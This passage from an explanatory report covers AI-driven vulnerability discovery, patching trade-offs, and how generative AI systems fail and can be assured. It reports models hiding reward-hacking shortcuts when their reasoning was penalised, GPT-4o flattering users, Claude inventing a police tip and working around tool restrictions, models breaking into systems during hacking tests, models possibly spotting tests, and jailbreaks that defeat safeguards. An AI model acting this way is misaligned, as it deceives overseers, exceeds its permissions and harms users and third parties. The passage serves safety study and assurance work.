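| Patches that Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight reported flaws, up from one in 16, but the backlog had tripled. At the average rate since the earlier count, just over three patches a day, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if no new reports arrived.

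These figures are rougher than they look. Anthropic may not know about every patch, and it sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some are probably false alarms. Outside security firms checked 6,376 findings and confirmed 94 per cent as real, but they counted bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, got a worse result from five findings: three false positives, one bug that wasn't a vulnerability and one real vulnerability.

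Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, describes Stenberg's case and compares severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but the maintainers' ratings come from Anthropic's own records. The security writer Bruce Schneier was more suspicious in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the May data "fishy" and objecting that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic has since published details of some findings, which allowed Garrity to check them.

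If the severity of the reported flaws is overstated, the backlog is less dangerous than it appears, but maintainers still have to read each report to find out whether it is trivial.

### Why fixing takes longer than finding

A model can search thousands of files at once, but people do most of the work that follows. They first have to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and check whether a fix already exists. Outside firms had done this for only about a sixth of the November findings. Of the 6,009 they confirmed, 1,862 had gone to maintainers.

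Next, a maintainer has to write the fix. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were already getting large numbers of worthless AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average probably leaves out bugs that are still unpatched, which may be the hardest ones. Mozilla could fix hundreds of flaws in a month because it knows its own code and more than 100 people contributed.

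A patch protects only the people who install it. Companies usually test patches first, because one might break something else they depend on, and installing it may mean restarting machines that customers are using. Some systems never get a patch. The maker of an old security camera may have gone out of business, and a factory may run a controller for years without stopping it to install one. Their owners can only keep attackers away from the flaw, for instance by disconnecting the device from the internet.

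The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", in which many more security updates arrive than before. A company with a small technical team then has to choose which updates to test properly and which to install on trust.

### When the fix is wrong

To be generous to the people who look for flaws, Rescorla assumed that patches never introduce new ones. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues measured how far this is from the truth by sampling fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. Depending on the system, at least 14.8 to 24.4 per cent of the fixes were wrong and affected users. About 43 per cent of the wrong fixes led to crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems, which suggests that 6 to 10 per cent of all the fixes did serious harm.

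A fix can be wrong because it repairs one route to the fault and misses another, or because other code relied on the old behaviour. Bugs that depend on timing, like the Therac-25's, were the hardest to fix, and 39 per cent of the fixes for them were wrong. People who had never worked on the file made 27 per cent of all the wrong fixes. That is worrying in a patch wave, when a project may need help from people who don't know its code.

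The study covered all kinds of bugs, and many security fixes are simpler than average. Adding a missing length check is easier than reordering several tasks that run at once. Testing tools have also improved since 2011. But if Firefox's rate of wrong fixes were similar to the study's, at least 60 of the 423 fixes would be wrong.

### Patch today or wait?

Suppose a company runs an online shop, and a security patch for its servers came out this morning. A bad patch would take the shop down and cost the company £200,000. An attacker who got in through the flaw it fixes would cost the company £2 million. If the company installs the patch on every server today, there is a 5 per cent chance that it will take the shop down. Testing the patch for a week first would reduce that chance to 1 per cent.

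The company could also install the patch on a tenth of its servers today and on the rest tomorrow if nothing goes wrong. Suppose this catches four out of five bad patches, and each one caught costs the company a tenth of what it otherwise would.

The best choice depends on how likely an attack is in any given week:

| Choice | Expected cost if the weekly risk is 0.1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
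| Everywhere today | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| After a week of testing | £4,000 | £42,000 | £102,000 |
| A tenth today, the rest tomorrow | £3,100 | £8,500 | £17,100 |

For example, waiting a week at a 2 per cent risk costs 0.01 × £200,000 + 0.02 × £2,000,000 = £42,000. Installing in two stages is the cheapest choice until the risk reaches about 2.5 per cent a week. Above that, installing the patch everywhere immediately is cheapest, even allowing for the chance of an outage.

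AI changes these sums in two ways. First, attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what a patch changed. A capable model makes this quicker, so the risk rises soon after the patch comes out. Second, AI can increase the number of patches. If ten arrive together and the company can test only one a week, the last waits ten weeks. Even at the lowest risk in the table, its expected cost is then £22,000, more than twice the cost of installing it untested.

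The two-stage option works only if a bad patch causes noticeable problems within a day. The Windows fault that caused Microsoft's outage in November 2026 took more than three months to become noticeable.

### Did patching cause the November outages?

On 17 November, Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said the authorities believed that month's outages had happened because companies were patching vulnerabilities "on much larger scale" than before. He ruled out cyberattacks (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*).

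The two best-documented outages don't fit this explanation well. Microsoft's began with a latent defect from a July update and the FAA's with a new router, but neither organisation blames a security patch. Among that week's other incidents, only the NSA's came with explicit reports of vulnerability work.

Clayton may have seen evidence that the companies haven't published. The maintenance that took some of Microsoft's servers offline could have included security patching, which would then have contributed to the outage without being the source of the fault. Engineers who spend their week on urgent patches also have less time to check a router installation, and an incident report is unlikely to list that as a cause. But the timing of an outage is weak evidence that patching caused it, because if a company installs patches on most working days, nearly every outage will come soon after one.

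There is better support for the more modest claim that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. Former security officials warn of this in DiMolfetta's *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (2026), and the figures from Yin and colleagues make it likely. To test Clayton's explanation, investigators would need to compare the share of outages that began with a security patch before April 2026 with the share afterwards.

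### Will attackers or defenders gain more?

Mozilla argues that making flaws easier to find favours defenders. In the past, an attacker could spend months of expert work finding one flaw that the defenders' tools had missed. If a model can find the same flaw with little effort, the defenders can find it too. They can also search the code before releasing it, so users never need a patch for the flaws they catch. Mozilla plans to scan each change to Firefox as it is made. Its earlier work on the browser's design also helped. The AI models repeatedly failed to escape the part of Firefox that isolates web pages by one route, because Mozilla had blocked that whole approach instead of fixing its flaws one at a time.

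An attacker with a similar model, however, doesn't have to warn anyone, avoid breaking other people's software or wait for users to install anything. Anthropic itself warned in May that the period in which people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly would bring new risks. The supply of flaws also may not stay finite. Mozilla admits that AI could make programs too complicated for people to understand, and their bugs might then become harder to find as fast as models get better at finding them.

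AI has probably raised *p* in Rescorla's formula. Even in 2004, a critic on a mailing list told Rescorla that in his experience people often found the same bugs. Garrity counted 18 of Anthropic's findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, found and fixed first. Those finders were friendly, but attackers can search the same code. If an attacker is certain to find the flaw, keeping quiet is worse, because *A* + *S* is more than *A*. Rescorla answered that harm in a few years is better than harm today, but that matters little if attackers would find the flaw within weeks.

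So looking for flaws makes more sense now than it did in 2004, at least for those who can fix what they find. Firefox's users are probably safer than they were in January, but people who rely on an old device that nobody updates are probably less safe, because the same models help attackers and there is no patch.

A count of published vulnerabilities can't show whether finding flaws faster makes software safer overall. Epoch AI, a research group, recorded a sharp rise in the count at 21 large organisations in 2026 and thinks that easier discovery almost certainly explains some of it. The count would rise whether defenders were removing most of a small number of remaining flaws or a tiny fraction of a huge number.

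A better test would be to have two teams search the same code independently and see how much their findings overlap. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 are the same. The first team has found half of what the second found, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total around 200. If only two are the same, the estimate rises to 4,000. Similar models would tend to find the same easy flaws, which would make the estimate too low, so the teams should use methods as different as possible. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic lowered some of its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates of its other findings. This hints at overlap, but all of those findings came from Claude models.

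The overlap would show whether the flaws are running out, but not whether users get the fixes in time. For that, researchers would need to know when most users had installed the fix for each serious flaw and when the flaw was first attacked. Software makers with automatic updates can often measure when users install a fix. The date of the first attack is harder to get, because victims may not notice an attack for months and often don't report it when they do.

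## How do generative AI systems fail when nobody attacks them?

The language models that found thousands of flaws in other people's software also fail, often with no attacker involved. Sometimes the software that runs the model has an ordinary bug. Sometimes a mistake in training changes how the model behaves, or training goes as planned but rewards the wrong thing. Agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser, also take actions that nobody intended. Developers have published accounts of all four kinds of failure.

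### Bugs in the software that runs the model

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's model Claude got noticeably worse answers than before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three bugs in the software around the model.

| Bug | What it did | Requests affected | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long texts | 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, at first, and 16% in the worst hour | From 5 August; the fix began on 4 September |
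| Corruption | Made very unlikely fragments of text probable, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Anthropic gave no figure | 25 August to 2 September |
| Selection | Sometimes dropped the most probable fragment | Anthropic gave no figure, but confirmed the bug in one model and suspected it in two others | Late August to 12 September |

The routing bug became much worse on 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers sent more of them to the wrong ones. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The system also tended to keep sending a user's requests to the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

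The selection bug had been latent for months. The software picks each fragment of an answer at random, after discarding the least likely candidates. After "The capital of France is", for example, "Paris" might have a probability of 97 per cent. If the software discards "Paris" by mistake, it has to choose from candidates that together had a probability of only 3 per cent.

In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable fragment occasionally vanished, and they added a workaround. They traced the problem to a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, which could cause different parts of the program to identify different fragments as the most probable. The Patriot's software had a similar mixture of more and less accurate routines. In August 2025 they corrected the arithmetic and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second fault in a fast, approximate method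 for finding the most probable fragments. That method sometimes gave completely wrong results, depending on such things as how many requests the chips were handling together, so the same question could fail once and work the next time.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, and had released the changes to small groups first. It says the evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the results were too noisy. Suppose a model normally gets 80 per cent of a 500-question benchmark right. Chance alone typically moves the score by about two points. If 0.8 per cent of requests went to the wrong server and all of them failed, the score would drop by only 0.64 points. Distinguishing that drop from chance would take roughly 30,000 questions both before and after the change. Many misrouted requests probably still got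 a usable answer, which would make the drop even smaller.

Users' complaints were the better signal, but they were hard to interpret because each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

### A misplaced penalty in training

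In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a scoring system rates the model's attempts, and training makes highly rated attempts more likely. Sometimes an attempt gets a high rating through a shortcut, such as a program that returns the answers the tests expect without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can often spot reward hacking by reading that reasoning, because the shortcut tends to appear there.

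Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts fell by accident on the model's written reasoning. It was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
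|---|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | 11.2% | 36.4% |

If the first row fairly measures how many shortcuts the model took, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it took without mentioning them rose from 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a 61 per cent improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

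In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring, the mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the runs were small. According to Dragan and Popa, results like this are why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The updated model's responses flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

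OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the model's flattery to combining several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes may have weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the main reward scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. A modest increase in the weight given to user ratings can then make the flattering answer score higher overall.

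| Weight on users' thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training makes frank answers more likely when the secondary reward has 30 per cent of the weight, but makes flattering answers more likely at 40 per cent, even though the main reward still has more weight.

The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the test users liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

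The A/B test could hardly have exposed the problem, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that training had just begun to reward. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly looked for harm by malicious users, and this failure involved none. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages this kind of flattery, usually called sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it.

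### Actions that nobody asked for

On 18 July 2026 another Claude model, Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of those pages had a form for tips.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote in its tip, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions".

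The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases from tests and from the company's own use of Claude. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a browsing tool. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task within a restriction, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. The tip fits that description less well, because nothing seems to have been blocking the model. Anthropic judged the effects of all these cases minimal, but it has suspended live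 internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

It considers four earlier incidents more serious. In those, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Actions that would have been harmless in a simulation became break-ins because the instructions described the environment incorrectly, much as Ariane 5's navigation software relied on incorrect assumptions about the rocket.

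Such actions are also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of test sessions and found three incidents. It missed a set of sessions with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious.

### Confident false answers

A more familiar failure is the confident false answer, often called a hallucination. A model may generate a nonexistent court case or a wrong date of birth as fluently as it generates a correct answer. As with Horizon's false shortfalls, nothing on the screen distinguishes the error from a correct result.

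In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training produces false answers and that the usual way of scoring models keeps them common. They start from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. They prove that, apart from some correction terms, a model's rate of false output is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid.

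Some facts can't be worked out from a pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples, but it can't deduce an obscure person's birthday from other people's. Statisticians use the share of things seen only once to estimate how much they haven't seen at all, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. On this reasoning, Kalai and colleagues expect that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The model produces a date rather than "I don't know" because the words "her birthday is" almost always come before a date in the training text.

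A model could still learn to admit ignorance later. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, and honesty is worth nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. With confidence *c*, the expected score for answering is

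*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75 per cent, a mistake costs three points.

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its 2025 models on a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model scores higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers as the newer one. Subtracting one point for each mistake would give the older model a score of −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4.

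Wei Xing, in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025), objected that people would soon abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to, say, 30 per cent of their questions. The objection doesn't refute the mathematics, but it suggests that benchmarks are only part of the problem. If users prefer confident answers, a company that trains on their approval will reward guessing however the benchmarks are scored. The GPT-4o update shows how strongly that kind of reward can affect a model's behaviour.

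The proposed scoring also works only if the model's confidence reliably indicates whether it is right, which isn't guaranteed on unfamiliar questions. The birthday argument covers facts that are rare in the training text, but it doesn't explain why a model misreports a document the user has just given it. Kalai and colleagues argue convincingly that ordinary training can be expected to produce some false answers. Their claim that scoring keeps these answers common is plausible but less well tested, since they surveyed benchmarks and didn't train models under the new rule to see what changed.

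### What is a fault when nobody wrote a specification?

The AI cases fit the chain of fault, error and failure to different degrees.

| Case | Candidate for the fault | What the behaviour departed from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's worse answers | Routing, configuration and selection code | What the same model does on a correctly working server |
| Google's training run | A penalty on the wrong text | Google's policy of not penalising reasoning |
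| GPT-4o's flattery | The balance of rewards | OpenAI's Model Spec |
| The police tip | A gap in the instructions, or the model's training | What a sensible person would have understood |
| False answers | The aim of predicting text, or the scoring | The truth |

Claude's serving bugs completely fit the distinction between error and failure. The wrong probabilities are the error, and the Thai characters in the output are the failure. Even without a specification, engineers can detect such an error by checking whether two servers running the same model assign the same probabilities to the next fragment of text.

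Google's case fits if training is treated as a program that outputs another program. The misplaced penalty is a fault in the first program, which produced a model that hides its shortcuts. GPT-4o's case is less clear because no specification gives the correct weight for a thumbs-up. The fault is therefore in the choice of objective, like the wrong requirements behind many spacecraft errors. OpenAI also changed several things at once, and its account doesn't include a comparison like Google's that would isolate the effect of any one change.

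In the cases of the police tip and the false answers, it is hard to point to any error inside the model. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and those that contribute to a false birthday also contribute to true ones. Littlewood's rule that a program which fails on an input will fail on it every time does not hold either. If a model answers a question falsely one time in 50, a tester who asks once has a 98 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

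Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so somebody has to judge which cause to blame. For a learned system, a workable definition of a fault might be anything in the code, data, rewards or instructions that developers could change to make the failure rarer without making the system worse overall. The missing rule about forms would then count as a fault, and so would a scoring rule that rewards guessing.

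The definition has two drawbacks. It makes a fault a matter of degree, and it can place blame where few people would. If a temporary worker had sent the police an invented sighting, few people would blame the instructions for not mentioning forms. Employers rely on workers' common sense to fill such gaps, and developers increasingly rely on models to do the same, because nobody can list every action that would be wrong on every website.

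CrowdStrike's engineers could add one bounds check and know the program would never again read past the end of that list. Anthropic can forbid form submissions and train its models to stop more often, but it will have to measure how often they still do something similar.

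## What can be assured about a generative AI system?

Developers start measuring how often a model does something it shouldn't with the same arithmetic they use for any other program. If they test a model on 10,000 randomly chosen requests and find no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. But people query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. At a billion responses a day, that bound still allows up to 300,000 failures a day.

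The developers would need three billion clean tests to get the limit below one failure a day. Someone checking one answer a minute, day and night, would take about 5,700 years to finish them. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives even odds that the next 10,000 answers will be clean if the only evidence is a record of 10,000 clean answers. At a billion answers a day, the model produces 10,000 in less than a second.

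How much 300,000 failures a day matter depends on the kind of failure. Giving users that many wrong birthdays is probably acceptable, but giving them that many sets of instructions for a weapon is not.

### Why a clean test may not carry over

Even the weak limit holds only if the test requests resemble real ones, the model doesn't change, and it behaves the same way in tests as in use. All three assumptions are doubtful for a language model.

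The way a model is used changes when new people start using it or existing users find new purposes for it, and a small change of wording can matter a lot. Angell and colleagues took 309 harmful questions and had a separate model reword each one 25 times, with no attempt at trickery, then estimated how likely several small models were to give a harmful answer. For one question about spreading hostility to foreigners, the probability for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28 per cent with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A test that used only the original wording would have missed this risk.

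Developers also keep changing their models. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, and bugs in how Anthropic served Claude that summer changed its answers, though the model itself stayed the same. Under the cautious rule for repaired programs, each change resets the count of clean tests to zero. A company that builds its product on somebody else's model may not know about a change, so Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, advise such companies to run their tests continuously.

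The third assumption is rarely a problem when testing ordinary software. A painkiller pump, for example, can't detect that it is being tested, but language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a request looks like a test. If a model identifies 90 per cent of the tests and behaves better in those than it would in use, 10,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 1,000, and the limit rises to three million failures a day. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Training could produce similar behaviour in a model without anyone intending it.

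### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Developers can learn more from a small test by looking at probabilities instead of single answers. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on the thousandth attempt. When Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B once each, both models gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them. After 10,000 attempts at each question, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent and Qwen to 64 per cent.

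Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict failures that a test is too small to show:

1. They take a sample of questions and measure, for each one, the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the behaviour they are worried about.
2. They convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and keep the ten highest.
3. They fit a straight line through those ten, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the number of questions on the other. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of questions.

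The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It is easier to follow with the probabilities written as powers of ten. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions then divides the exponent by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two:

| Number of questions | Probability of failure for the worst question | Basis |
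|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻², or 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹, or 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no failures, but the forecast for 100,000 questions includes one that causes a failure one time in ten.

A probability of 10⁻⁸ is too small to measure by asking the same question repeatedly. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a single dangerous sentence by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigned to its successive fragments. This is quick, but it leaves out every other wording of the same information.

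Tests of the method used requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 questions, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all sample sizes and models, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. The average error across all forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of those misses probably involved tiny probabilities, where even a large factor makes little practical difference. Only about a third of the forecasts were too low, and a safety test does less harm by overestimating a risk than by underestimating it.

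In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled up to 500 whole answers to each question from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their forecasts of whether the worst question would succeed in more than half of attempts were right 75 per cent of the time.

Estimating how often a model gives rare harmful answers can take many samples, and Angell and colleagues found a way to use fewer. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model, sample from that, and correct for the difference between the two versions. Suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and each of those answers is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original model. The estimated rate for the original is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. With direct sampling, a tester would need about 10,000 attempts to expect one such answer. On their benchmarks, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20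 times fewer samples. But it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which most outside testers of commercial models don't have. They tried it only on small open models that don't reason before answering, and they relied on other models to judge the answers.

The forecasts have more serious limits. Jones and colleagues assumed that test questions and real ones come from the same source and that nobody adapts their questions to the model. They never forecast for more than 1,000 times the size of the test, but a billion requests is a million times the size of a 1,000-question test. Somebody also has to name the behaviour beforehand, and probably nobody was estimating the chance of a false tip before Claude Haiku 4.5 sent one to the Philadelphia police. A low forecast is therefore only modest evidence that a release is safe, though a high one is a good reason to delay it.

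### Putting the assurance outside the model

Bloomfield and Rushby don't think any amount of this kind of testing is enough. They write that black-box tests, which look only at inputs and outputs, "deliver very low confidence". Their own argument for trusting aircraft software after a feasible amount of testing depends on experts who know in detail how the program works. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a large language model, so Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the argument can be used for one.

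They prefer to trust the model as little as possible and base assurance on guards and the rest of the system. In 2024 they reviewed companies' and governments' AI safety frameworks and found that nearly all relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

The police tip is a good case for guards. Anthropic's instructions to the model didn't mention forms, but a guard in the browsing software could have blocked every form submission without interpreting its content. It would also have blocked harmless search boxes, so the engineers would have to allow some forms and analyse each exception, which is tedious but possible.

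It is much harder to see what a guard could do for an assistant that answers any question from anybody, because text has no equivalent of a reactor's limits on pressure and temperature. The same answer about a paracetamol dose may be right for an adult and dangerous for a small child. Telling the two cases apart requires understanding the conversation, so the guard has to be something like a language model. It may then miss the same errors as the model it checks, just as models often fail on the same programming problems.

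Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the hazards of a general-purpose model depend on how people use it, and that guards based on ethics or other general rules can give only weak assurance. To apply such a rule, a guard needs an accurate picture of the situation, and usually only another AI system can supply one. Self-driving cars have the same problem, because a guard that stops the car from hitting a cyclist has to detect the cyclist. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest stacking guards in layers, with simple guards monitoring those that use AI, and working out the hazards of some representative applications in detail.

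The objection seems right about what a model writes but weaker about what it does. An agent can write any sentence, but if its only actions are looking up an account, issuing a refund and passing the customer to a person, engineers can cap refunds and prove that the cap holds. A bank may therefore find it easier to assure an agent with those three tools than a chatbot that only gives advice. This advantage disappears once the agent has an unrestricted web browser or a command line, because the number of possible actions is then nearly as large as the number of possible sentences.

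### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal from 2024, "guaranteed safe AI", aims for proof. It has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks that the AI meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency runs a related programme called Safeguarded AI.

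The proposal calls the strategy "promising and underexplored" and argues for researching it, but does not yet show that it works. The proofs that Claude wrote for 123 software libraries come close to the scheme in one narrow area. Their world model is a mathematical description of a processor and of Linux, the specification is that the program exits without a crash, and the verifier is a proof checker. This works because engineers designed the processor and wrote down how it behaves. The guarantee applies only to the libraries, not to Claude.

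A proof about an assistant that gives medical advice would need a world model that includes patients, and it would be only as good as that model. Even a proof about the painkiller pump doesn't cover what a nurse does with a syringe.

Bloomfield and Rushby think more highly of this proposal than of the other frameworks they examined, but they find only three of the eight steps of critical-systems engineering in it: describing the environment, specifying safety and verifying. Hazard analysis, validation of the requirements and the overall assurance case are missing or at best implicit, and in their experience these steps are the hardest and most likely to go wrong. Hazard analysis matters because a verifier can't detect a hazard that is missing from the world model.

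### Developers' safety cases

Developers can't wait for such proofs, since they release new models every few months. Some have begun to publish arguments that resemble safety cases.

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it isn't capable of the harm in question, but this works only until models improve. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. From then on, the safety argument about those weapons had to rest on the safeguards.

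In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on a different danger, that the same model might sabotage people's work on its own initiative. The company argued that the risk of this leading to a catastrophe was very low but not zero. Its reasons for thinking the risk low included that the model showed no sign of consistent harmful goals and would have had trouble hiding what it was doing. METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with all the reasoning. Anthropic published similar reports on later models in 2026.

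These documents show that a developer can explain its reasons in enough detail for outsiders to dispute them, which is an advance on a list of test scores. They don't establish a failure rate. "Very low" is a judgement by people who know the model well but can't explain how it produces a particular answer, and part of the evidence comes from tests that the model may have recognised as tests. The reviewers can check whether the evidence supports the claims, but it is much harder for them to tell whether a hazard is missing, as one was from BAE's safety case for the Nimrod.

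Developers have also moved some way towards Bloomfield and Rushby's position by adding separate filters that screen the requests their models receive and the answers they give. These filters are usually AI models too, so their value depends on how well they resist people trying to get past them.

### Safeguards against adaptive attackers

Published defences against attacks on generative AI models have a poor record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 recent defences meant to stop users from getting forbidden answers or outsiders from hijacking a model through the text it reads. Most of the original publications had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

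The original tests had typically used a fixed list of known attacks, or automatic methods that took no account of the defence. A defence that blocks every attack on such a list has passed a test on the wrong operational profile, because real attackers also try other attacks. But the 12 defences were mostly research proposals, and Nasr and colleagues tested each one alone. A company can combine several defences, watch for suspicious accounts and change its filters after an attack, so the result doesn't show how well a commercial service would resist attacks.

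The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from the leading companies. A universal jailbreak is a way round a model's safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts found one in every system they tested, but doing so took them more and more time. For biological misuse, the time rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI talk, Davies (2025) describes an increase from ten minutes to seven hours for some models.

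Davies attributes models' resistance to misuse to the work developers put into safeguards rather than to the models' growing intelligence. Differences in general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. This is encouraging because a company can decide to spend more on safeguards, but it also means that a more capable model won't necessarily be harder to misuse. Davies also found that safeguards were 15 times easier to get past on models with freely available weights than on closed ones.

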